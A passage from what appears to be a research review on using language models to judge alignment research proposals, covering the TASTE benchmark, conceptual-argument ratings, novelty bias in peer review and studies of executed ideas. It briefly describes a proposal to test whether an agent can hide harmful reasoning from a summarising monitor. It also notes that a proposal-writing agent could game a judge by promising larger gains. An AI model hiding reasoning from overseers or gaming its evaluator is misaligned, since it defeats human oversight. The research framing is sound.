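| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 61% | 33% | 44% |
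| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 59% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

When the models could see the question, all five did worse than chance on same-question pairs, apparently because they judged how well the proposals answered it. They had been told to ignore this but mostly did not. It drove the verdict in 42% of their explanations for same-question pairs, but only 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points on average.

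This would be a problem for a laboratory, because a hundred proposals for reducing deception all answer the same question. But 18 pairs give a margin of error of about 23 points, so Fable 5's 31% could be due to chance. Sixteen of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs, which makes a common bias more likely, although they may all have misjudged the same few proposals. Hiding the question is easy, but none of the five models did clearly better than chance even when it was hidden.

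Fable 5's 69% on different questions is more encouraging, since other researchers agreed with the label on 76% of those pairs. With 74 pairs, the difference between the two figures is not statistically significant.

### Importance, tractability and novelty

In an appendix, Baig and colleagues examine which qualities are associated with the models' choices. For each pair, they separately asked the same five models which project's results would matter more for making advanced AI safer, which project a competent team of two was more likely to finish within the fellowship, and which idea was newer relative to the existing literature. They then correlated each model's answers with its own overall choices in the main test and with the human researchers' choices. In each cell below, the first number is the correlation with the model's choices and the second is with the researchers' choices.

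| Model | Importance | Tractability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.75 / 0.23 | −0.34 / −0.36 | 0.12 / 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.83 / 0.07 | −0.32 / −0.41 | −0.22 / 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.74 / 0.09 | −0.42 / −0.40 | −0.04 / 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 / 0.07 | −0.28 / −0.29 | −0.01 / 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 / 0.18 | −0.44 / −0.42 | 0.03 / 0.40 |

The models could predict which proposals the researchers would find new, but this barely affected their choices. They mostly chose the proposals they rated as important, and those ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences. Fable 5 and Kimi K3, the two highest scorers in the main test, also had the importance ratings closest to the researchers' choices.

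A rough calculation shows how much the models gave up. Suppose a model's ratings for the pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the pairs in which the researcher chose the first proposal and one for the rest. If the ratings have a correlation r with the researchers' choices, then always picking the higher-rated proposal gives an accuracy of

Φ(r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Choosing by novelty alone would then match the researchers on about 65% to 72% of pairs. For Opus 4.8 the figure is 72%, compared with the 55% it actually scored. Choosing by importance alone would give 53% to 59%.

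This result does not yet show how to build a better judge. Novelty was singled out after the answers were known, and a correlation from 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.2. The repeated proposals widen that margin, because one novel proposal that won all ten of its pairs could account for much of the effect. The scoring scale may also have exaggerated how much the researchers cared about novelty. A score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, and the researchers were instructed to penalise work that added nothing to well-known public papers. The models were given those instructions too, though, so any push towards novelty also applied to them.

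Both the researchers and the models tended to choose less tractable projects. The paper's text gives a correlation of roughly −0.2 between tractability and the researchers' choices, but the chart values reproduced in the table above are stronger. The models thus neglected novelty without favouring easy projects. Ambitious proposals are often both newer and harder to finish, and the researchers were allowed to disregard whether a project was too large, so this doesn't mean that either group values difficulty itself. A laboratory with enough compute for only five projects would have to take their size into account.

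### Objections to the comparison

The researchers who set the correct answers and those who supplied the human baseline had discussed their verdicts with a colleague, while each model answered alone. Researchers without a discussion did little better than chance on the full set of pairs, so it is misleading to say only that models are worse than people at judging alignment proposals. The benchmark's developers accept that a more precise conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion, but they left this qualification out because each label took two people less than an hour. They think giving a reasoning model more computation is a fairer equivalent of discussion than prompting it to imitate a conversation, because a capable model should use the extra computation more efficiently. The results support this for Fable 5, but most of the other models gained little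 from extra effort. A debate between different models might correct misreadings that one model repeats however long it thinks, but nobody has yet tried this on TASTE.

Another concern is that reading and discussing each proposal took about ten minutes in total, for projects that would occupy two people for four months. The models also apparently could not search the literature, although ignorance of earlier work caused 9% of the human disagreements. More time might help the researchers and the models by different amounts, so the gap between them could shrink or grow.

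The more basic objection is that TASTE measures what researchers prefer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones succeed. As with peer reviewers, a mistake shared by the whole group would count as the correct answer. Baig and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of one part of research judgment and argue that a model that can predict experts' preferences could stand in for their feedback. They expect other groups to build benchmarks around measurable results anyway, but doubt that skill on those benchmarks will automatically carry over to research without a clear measure of success. They think judgment in that kind of research is what needs testing.

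Another worry is that a test of research taste will help companies train better researchers of every kind, including those who make models more powerful. The test's developers reply that improvements on one hard-to-verify task probably do not transfer easily to others, since models would otherwise already be much stronger. But if taste transfers so poorly, a judge that learned to do well on these 92 pairs might not be much better at choosing next year's proposals, which would be a problem for the plan to automate alignment research.

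The 19 models also do not include GPT-6 Astra. When Liu and colleagues tested judgments of research ideas in AI, GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

### A blind trial against human proposals

TASTE compares machine-written proposals only with one another. In December 2025, before building TASTE, Baig and colleagues entered two machine-written proposals in the real selection for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. An earlier system had produced 40 proposals on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. One of the researchers picked three, and two colleagues chose the best two of those. They then put the proposals into the usual format and made small style changes.

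One proposal was to test many prompt formats to find those that make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reached its answer. The selectors ranked it last. The other was to test whether an AI agent could hide harmful reasoning from a second model that summarises the agent's work for human overseers. It came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a machine had written either proposal.

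Two proposals are far too few to show how good machine-written proposals are. The trial is also evidence about human judgment, because three researchers had selected these two as the best of 40, and the people at the meeting ranked one of them last. Either the two groups wanted different things, or most of the 40 were even worse.

Based on the trial and their other feedback, Baig and colleagues believe that with some effort on the prompts and a person choosing among the results, models can produce proposals that researchers consider comparable to human ones after up to half an hour of reading. They attribute this partly to good proposals and partly to the limits of quick review.

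A larger comparison between reworded human proposals and machine-written ones was inconclusive. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result could be pure noise. The raters did not record their confidence or hold discussions, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the comparison would have needed both more time and a discussion stage.

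### Judging arguments instead of proposals

People agree much more when they judge one argument at a time. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers "conceptual" questions, which have no accessible correct answer or agreed method but on which people can make progress by arguing. Much of alignment research raises such questions, for example whether a result in a small model is evidence about a much more capable one. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a particular objection damages a position, rather than whether the position is true. People can often settle this even when they disagree about the conclusion.

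The dataset, later named LMCA, originally contained 951 objections to 442 short texts on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated how central each objection was to the text, how strongly it undermined its target, how correct and clear it was, and how much of it was irrelevant. They also gave each objection an overall rating from 0 to 1. Rating a short example took 5 to 15 minutes.

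In one text, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection in the dataset is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it whether or not Bertie has any such duty. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 called it excellent and gave it 0.9. A judge that makes this sort of mistake could reject a sound proposal because of a plausible but mistaken criticism.

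Even so, the models of mid-2025 did much better here than those of 2026 did on TASTE. Cooper and colleagues compared how models and humans rated pairs of objections to the same text. When a model put a pair in the wrong order, it received a penalty equal to the difference between the two human ratings. The average penalty per pair was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5. This means GPT-5 ordered roughly 77% of the pairs correctly, with each pair weighted by the difference between its human ratings.

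GPT-5 still agreed less with the main expert, Cooper, than other people did. On the 209 objections that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a weighted average of the scores, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training does not carry over to conceptual questions.

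People agreed much more when they had more time. Four to six people rated a set of 52 objections separately, then discussed them in meetings for seven to eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Their final ratings differed from the group's average by only 0.058 to 0.069, and just three large disagreements remained. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169. This comparison favors the people because their own ratings are part of the average, and the raters mostly worked together. Still, the increase in agreement suggests that the ten minutes per proposal in TASTE may have left a lot of avoidable disagreement.

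A judge could score well on this dataset by recognising who wrote each objection, because most of the machine-written objections are weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. As with the preference for machine-written questions that Sinhahajari and colleagues found, a good score may not carry over to a different mix of sources.

Newer models have improved. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into one index. LMCA, now enlarged to 1,461 arguments, counts for 60%. ACCoRD counts for 20% and checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model should never consider A and B together more probable than A alone. DTBench counts for the other 20% and has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour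 or the model interacts with copies of itself.

The LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1. The practical maximum is about 91 because human ratings are noisy, though Epoch AI says even an ideal judge would reach only about 85. LMCA scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect them to start levelling off in about a year. On DTBench, Fable 5 already answers 98% of the questions correctly.

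Opus 5 therefore led on conceptual reasoning in the same month that it scored 51% on TASTE. TASTE's small size may be enough to explain this difference, since Opus 5 scored 62% when asked for its own judgment. But the tasks also differ. A judge can assess an objection mostly from the objection and the text it addresses, while the value of a proposal depends on what earlier researchers have tried and how the experiments will turn out. Expectations about results were the most common cause of disagreement among the TASTE researchers. A laboratory may therefore have better reason to ask a current model to criticise the reasoning in a proposal than to ask it which of two proposals to fund.

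## Whether machine judges favour incremental work

Incremental work extends or combines known results and has a high chance of a modest gain. People who say that machine judges favour it may mean that the judges cannot tell which ideas are new, that they can tell but give novelty no weight, or that they mark new ideas down. A judge that cannot recognise novelty needs better knowledge of the literature. If it recognises novelty but gives it no weight, a laboratory can ask for a separate novelty score and add that to the total. A judge that marks new ideas down is worse than one that ignores novelty, because as a filter it would remove new proposals more often than random selection would.

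If a judge's overall scores are unrelated to how novel the ideas are, it may be failing to recognise novelty or giving it little weight, and asking it directly about novelty can show which. TASTE suggests that models give novelty little weight, since their answers about which proposal was newer matched the researchers' choices fairly well but hardly affected the models' own choices. Scores that fall as novelty rises suggest that the judge penalises novelty, though the penalty may be deserved because many new ideas are bad.

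### How people have treated novel work

Machine judges learn from human reviews, citations and other writing about research, so they could pick up any bias these contain. Evidence on whether people favour incremental work is mixed, and the answer seems to depend largely on whether they are judging plans or results.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 short proposals without knowing who had written them. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers. After they adjusted for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as the number of references, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points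 lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel. The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of this drop, while a little novelty raised scores.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments, which were possible for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Without them, the drop is 0.25 points, which could be chance. Boudreau and colleagues also cannot rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising. They do have evidence against another explanation, that novel proposals are simply harder to judge. That should have made evaluators' scores for those proposals more spread out, but the scores were not.

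Highly novel papers are more likely than others to become very highly cited, but this takes years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 over fourteen years. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field on this measure. Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of ending up among the most-cited 1%, and their citation counts varied more. But in the first three years, highly novel articles were less likely than other articles to be among the most cited. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. A judge trained on recent citations could therefore learn to rate highly novel work poorly.

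At journals, novelty seems to help. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, obtained the review files of 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. Their measure of novelty, called atypicality, also starts from pairs of journals in a reference list. Each pair gets the score

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Here "observed" is how often the year's papers cited the two journals together, and the other two terms come from simulations that shuffle citations at random. A low z means the pair is unusual. The tenth percentile of a manuscript's z-scores, with the sign reversed, measures its novelty, and the median measures its conventionality. A manuscript can score high on both if most of its journal pairs are common and a few are very unusual.

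The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. This was mainly due to editors, who accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally. Reviewers showed no clear preference overall, although those for the physics journals mildly favoured novelty. The difference was larger for conventionality, at 19.9 points between the top and bottom fifths. About half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing from the data.

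Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers might resist novel proposals but accept novel papers because a paper contains results that can change their minds about a claim they first thought unlikely. Suppose a reviewer gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. A proposal to test the claim leaves that estimate unchanged, but a paper with results that are fifty times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false should raise it to about 85%.

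Conference reviewers have seen a paper's results when they judge it. If a laboratory uses a machine judge trained on their reviews to assess proposals, the judge may mark surprising ideas down for lacking evidence that no proposal could contain.

### Machine reviews and disruptive papers

A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it instead of the work it built on. The usual measure, the CD index, is

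D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

where n₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ the number that cite both, and n₃ the number that cite only its references. D runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the older work, D is 0.4.

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared machine reviews with disruption, atypicality and human reviewers' scores. It used nine open-weight models and 28,033 papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS. In the first test, five models rated each paper's idea from its title, abstract and keywords. The best model's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the reviewers' scores, and Llama-3.3-70B's had almost none. The comparison was a little unfair, because the reviewers had rated whole papers. When all nine models read the full text, their average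 scores still ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, and they overrated the worst papers most.

For a smaller set of papers, the researchers also had figures for what happened after publication.

| Correlation of scores with | Human reviewers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Disruption | −0.09 | −0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Novelty | −0.10 | about 0.04 to 0.10 (most models) |
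| Conventionality | −0.13 | about 0.05 to 0.15 |

The disruption row is direct evidence of a penalty on disruptive work. Reviewers gave slightly lower scores to papers that turned out to be disruptive, and the gap was larger for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025.

The novelty row is ambiguous because Akella and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the z-scores, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did. The signs in the table suggest that Akella and colleagues did not. Novelty and conventionality come from the same list of z-scores, so without the reversal they should tend to rise and fall together, and their signs match each other in both the reviewers' results and the models'. If the scores were not reversed, the reviewers slightly preferred unusual papers and the models slightly preferred ordinary ones.

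The human column is hard to trust because of how the researchers chose the smaller set. The set combines highly cited papers that reviewers liked, highly cited papers that they disliked, and little-cited papers that they liked. Little-cited papers that reviewers disliked seem to be absent. Reviewers' ratings match citations for those papers, so leaving them out lowers the reviewers' correlation with citations. The effect on the other rows is hard to predict. The set may also be small. A later experiment on it compared 339 papers for gpt-oss-120b, and with that many papers the gap between −0.21 and −0.09 could be due to chance.

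A less troubling explanation for the penalty is that the judge could be rewarding thorough literature reviews. The more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite one of them, which lowers D. The judge would then give disruptive papers lower scores even if disruption itself had no effect on its scoring. The effect on a laboratory would be much the same, but the laboratory could fix it more easily by hiding the reference lists from the judge.

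### Recognising novelty and giving it weight

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, about disruption directly. The model read the titles and abstracts of 36,113 ICLR submissions and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each was to make other researchers abandon earlier directions. Its ratings had almost no correlation with two measures of disruption based on later citations. The model also did worse than chance at finding the most-cited 2% of papers, rating one of them above a randomly chosen other paper only 42% of the time. This second result proves little, because the prompt told the model that disruption and citations differ.

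Four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba gave judgments largely similar to GPT-4o-mini's. On a sample of 2,000 papers, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.60. The models seem to associate similar wording in abstracts with disruptive work, but GPT-4o-mini's judgments, at least, had little relation to how later papers cited the work.

Flaws in the citation measures may partly explain this result. The CD index covered only 35% of the papers, because many had too few links to others in the collection. The alternative that Huang prefers trains two lists of numbers for each paper, one reflecting earlier work and the other later work, and scores the paper by how far apart they are. When Huang changed how the software generated and ordered its training data, the new ranking of papers had a correlation of about −0.15 with the old one. Even a perfect judge of disruption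 might show no correlation with a measure that unstable. The same problem weakens Huang's finding that human reviewers' scores were unrelated to disruption.

Averages over whole topics should be somewhat steadier. Relative to how disruptive the papers later proved, reviewers scored text-to-video generation and vision transformers well above what would be expected, and quantum machine learning, active learning and safe reinforcement learning below. Safe reinforcement learning is the closest of these topics to alignment research, and a judge trained on the reviews could learn to undervalue it.

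A more direct test would use work that experts first dismissed and later accepted, but famous cases are unsuitable. Teplitskiy and colleagues recall that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction for being "too removed from reality", but a current model's training data includes the later physics that showed Fermi was right. Researchers would need a model trained only on text from before the experts changed their minds, or cases obscure enough to be absent from the model's training data.

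Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra recognise novelty better, but a judge can still learn to give novelty little weight from the labels used to test or train it. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines seven scores into one measure of a paper's value. Citations count for 29.5%, the journal's prestige for 15.3% and disruptiveness for 8.9%. One 1998 physics paper in the collection scores 79 out of 100 for disruptiveness but 46 overall.

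Gao and colleagues derived these weights from how well each score predicted citations and journal prestige. Disruptiveness predicted prestige poorly, so it received a low weight. These weights reasonably summarise which papers the scientific community rewards. But a judge that matched these labels perfectly would reproduce the community's indifference to disruption, even if it could identify disruptive papers well.

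### Why training on comparisons favours safe ideas

A judge can also learn to avoid risky ideas even when its labels are unbiased. Suppose a safe idea yields a gain of 1 with probability 0.8, a risky idea yields 20 with probability 0.05, and each otherwise yields nothing. The risky idea is worth more on average, 1.0 against 0.8. Now suppose researchers carry out many such pairs of ideas and record which idea in each pair did better.

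- The safe idea wins if it succeeds and the risky one fails, which happens in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the pairs.
- The risky idea wins whenever it succeeds, in 5% of the pairs.
- Both fail in the remaining 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%, which are ties.

Excluding ties, the safe idea wins about 94% of the time (0.76/0.81). A judge trained to pick the winner will therefore learn to pick the safe idea, and will have high pairwise accuracy. Even if the risky idea yielded 2,000 instead of 20, the safe one would still win 94% of these comparisons.

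This conflict arises in Scientific Judge. Its stated target is expected citations, which would favour the risky idea, but its training rewards picking the winner. The conflict is milder for finished papers, because the authors already know whether the experiment worked, than for proposals, where nearly all of the uncertainty remains.

Training on values instead of winners helps only if large gains keep their full size.

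| What the judge learns to predict | Safe idea | Risky idea | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the comparison, without ties | 94% | 6% | Safe |
| Average gain | 0.80 | 1.00 | Risky |
| Average gain, counting anything above 10 as 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Safe |
| Average of ln(1 + gain) | 0.55 | 0.15 | Safe |

Caps and logarithms are common because a few enormous citation counts would otherwise dominate training. ReviewGuard caps its target rating, and Gao and colleagues score citations partly on a logarithmic scale and partly by rank. These choices make training more stable, but they also remove much of the credit for rare, very large successes, which are what make a risky idea worth trying.

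A developer could keep the comparisons and weight each one by the difference in gain. The safe idea's wins would contribute 0.76 × 1 = 0.76. The risky idea's wins would contribute 0.05 × 19.2 = 0.96, because it beats the safe idea by 19.2 on average when it succeeds. The totals differ by 0.2, which is also the difference between the ideas' expected values, so the judge would learn to rate the risky one higher. Cooper and colleagues' test of conceptual arguments already weights mistakes in a similar way.

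The harder problem is a lack of data. A risky idea's results vary so much that researchers would have to test about 1,800 ideas of each kind before the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 exceeded the usual margin of error. A dozen or so comparisons would show that the safe idea usually wins. Any judge trained on a modest number of outcomes will therefore learn about reliability long before it learns about rare large gains.

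A laboratory could instead ask the judge to estimate an idea's chance of success and the gain if it succeeds, then multiply the two. This avoids needing thousands of results but makes the choice depend on very small probabilities. If the risky idea's true chance of success were 3% instead of 5%, it would be worth 0.6, less than the safe one. Probably no judge, human or machine, can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance by reading a proposal. An agent writing proposals could also raise its score by promising a larger gain.

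### Choosing a portfolio

A laboratory with compute for five projects can choose a mixture of safe and risky ideas, so it doesn't have to decide which kind is better in general.

| Five projects | Expected total | Chance of no gain at all | Chance of a total of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five safe | 4.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Four safe, one risky | 4.2 | 0.15% | 5% |
| Five risky | 5.0 | 77% | 23% |

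Replacing one safe idea with a risky one raises the expected total slightly and leaves almost no chance of getting nothing. The case for the swap is stronger if the five projects are alternative solutions to one problem, so that only the best result counts, because the expected best result then rises from 1.0 to about 1.9. A judge that ranks proposals one at a time will never select this mixture. It will choose five safe ideas if it ranks safe ideas higher, or five risky ones if it maximises expected value.

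Comparing batches rather than single ideas would reduce the bias towards safe ideas, but only slowly as the batches grow. Five risky ideas together beat five safe ones 23% of the time, and a hundred risky ideas beat a hundred safe ones about 64% of the time. Even a laboratory that ran a hundred risky projects would therefore have about one chance in three of doing worse than if it had run safe ones. A manager who judged the policy of running risky projects by its results could easily abandon it even if it was a good policy.

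These figures assume that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Five risky proposals that all depend on a model's written reasoning being honest would probably fail together, so the laboratory would in effect have made one bet. A judge choosing a portfolio has to notice such shared assumptions, which scores for individual proposals cannot show.

Differences between researchers are another source of variety. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposals. Some preferred opposite proposals in the same pair, for instance when one was more novel and the other more widely applicable. Fan and colleagues used 15 comparisons from each person to adapt a general model of scientific taste to that person's preferences.

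A judge trained on researchers' average opinion loses these differences. Suppose one of five researchers thinks a proposal is the best of a hundred and the other four think it mediocre. Its average score will probably keep it out of the top five. If each researcher, or a judge trained to imitate that researcher, chose one of the five proposals, this one would be selected. This keeps one shared prejudice from determining all five choices, though the minority opinion may still be wrong.

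A portfolio also needs a varied supply of proposals, and agents left to themselves do not provide one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, using only literature published by the end of 2025, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. Their measure of diversity is roughly the share of an idea's elements, such as its problem, motivation and approach, that no similar document in the same group has, with rarer elements counting for more. The human papers scored 84% to 88%. Proposals from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents scored 13% to 19% when the agents could choose their own topics, and 52% to 63% when the researchers assigned topics and let the agents see earlier proposals.

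Part of this narrowness is therefore easy to correct before any judge reads the proposals. If nobody corrects it, and many laboratories use the same few models to write and judge proposals, whole fields could study a narrower range of questions. The figures from Zhong and colleagues show how this might begin, but they describe only proposals, and people still decide which proposals become research.

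### Ideas that only sound new

The opposite worry is that machine judges give too much credit for novelty. They have rated machine-written ideas as more original than expert judgments support. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), machine reviewers scored machine-written papers higher than matched human-written papers. The researchers then took the 15 pairs where the machine-written paper led by the most and asked two people to judge each pair. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of the verdicts and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Choosing the most extreme pairs makes the machine reviewers look worse than they would on typical ones, and 30 verdicts are few, but people clearly did not share the machine reviewers' preference for these papers.

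Unusual proposals from agents may also deserve low scores. Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate agents' proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper from 2026 got the lowest ratings, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked. A judge that marked them down would be right on average. But the experts may have shared the caution that Boudreau and colleagues found in grant evaluators, and an average rating is weak evidence of whether a few of the strangest proposals were very valuable.

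Both worries can be justified at once, because sounding new is different from being new. A proposal sounds new if it has unfamiliar terms, an ambitious abstract or a rare combination of topics. It is new if it departs from what researchers already know or believe, even in plain language. A judge could reward proposals for sounding new and ignore or penalise actual novelty, so that it scores "epistemic humility gradients" too high and a plainly worded challenge to an accepted method too low.

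Researchers could test this by having experts pick established and new ideas of similar quality, then writing up each idea in both plain and novel-sounding language. Comparing the judge's scores for the two versions of an idea would show how much it rewards style. Comparing its scores for established and new ideas written in the same style would show how it treats novelty itself.

If a laboratory gives a judge's novelty score more weight to offset a bias towards incremental work, it will promote proposals that only sound new along with those that are new. Before rewarding novelty, it would do better to rewrite every proposal in the same plain style and check it against the closest earlier papers. It could then reserve one or two of its five places for risky ideas that pass.

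## What happens when the judged ideas are carried out

A judge's score for a proposal is a forecast, and carrying out the proposal tests that forecast. Citations, reviews and experts' preferences can't replace this test, because a whole community can admire a method that doesn't work. Execution is still an imperfect test, since a good idea can fail through bad implementation and an experiment's results cover only what its designers chose to measure. It is also expensive, so most studies that include it are small or limited to ideas that a computer can test in a few hours.

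### Ideas that looked better than they were

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as safety, bias and factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by comparing pairs. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing their origin. The agent's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the agent's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

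The human ideas were probably not their authors' best, since 37 of the 49 authors came up with theirs during the study. The raters also agreed very little. When Si and colleagues split the raters into two groups, the groups agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter. Claude's pairwise ranking matched the raters 53% of the time, although the same method had picked accepted ICLR papers over rejected ones with 71% accuracy.

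To find out which ideas worked, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each a human or machine idea on a topic they knew. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

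| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up below the human ideas. With only 24 machine and 19 human projects, the final differences could be due to chance. But the machine ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and that difference is statistically significant.

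Some of that difference may still come from which ideas people happened to carry out. The 24 machine ideas started with an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, higher than the 2024 study's averages of 5.48 for the agent's top-ranked ideas and 5.57 for a second set of machine ideas picked by one of the researchers. The 19 human ideas started slightly below the human average of 5.10. Because raters agree so little, much of these deviations is noise and disappears when new people do the rating. Measured from the 2024 averages, the machine ideas' effectiveness fell by about 1.1 points more than the human ideas', rather than 1.8.

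The raters' comments suggest another reason for the fall. Before execution, many raters assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple prompt, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with well-known alternatives. Some machine proposals were also impractical. Six called for experts or native speakers to assess the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead, and one relied on a dataset that does not exist. Leaving out the six made little difference. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because failure does not make an idea less new. Disappointing results may have lowered all the scores, or reviewers may have recognised more familiar elements once they saw the details.

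Even within each group, the early ratings barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ones, and for the excitement scores of machine ideas it was −0.32. This matters even if agents write all of a laboratory's proposals, because weak correlations mean the ranking changes, whereas an equal fall in every score would leave it the same. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, and noisy ratings could hide a moderate relationship. The later scores are also still opinions, though about results. Even so, a machine judge that perfectly reproduced the experts' initial ratings would have been a poor guide to these projects, and machine judges' preference for machine-written ideas could make their guidance worse.

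The ideas were all about prompting and came from a model released in June 2024, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about the ideas current models would propose.

### Predicting results before running the experiment

A judge might do better at a narrower question, such as which of two methods will score higher on particular benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of methods that a single paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The correct answer was the method that won on more of them. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarised older papers. On 1,585 pairs that included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the system picked the winner 77% of the time.

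Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored just over 51%. The test required the right answer in both orders, as Tong and colleagues' did, so guessing would score about 25%, and the untrained model's ordinary pairwise accuracy could be anywhere from 51% to 76%. Wen and colleagues nevertheless describe its score as no better than guessing.

The comparison with experts used 45 of the harder pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time. The trained system was right 64.4% of the time, a lead of seven pairs that could be due to chance. On average, a researcher's answer matched the majority verdict 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. Experts therefore seem close to guessing on pairs like these, which makes them an easy baseline to beat.

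Authors usually report that their own new method wins, so the system could have used the shortcut of picking the newer method. That shortcut would fail on pairs where the older method won, but the system's accuracy did not collapse on them. Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest 289 other features that might reveal the winner, such as being more specialised. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where a feature correctly indicated the winner and 69% where it did not, so such shortcuts may explain part of the performance but not all of it.

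The most realistic test used 33 comparisons from then-unpublished projects that people had carried out for Si and colleagues. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat its baseline and was right 63.6% of the time. With so few comparisons, its true accuracy could be from about 47% to 80%.

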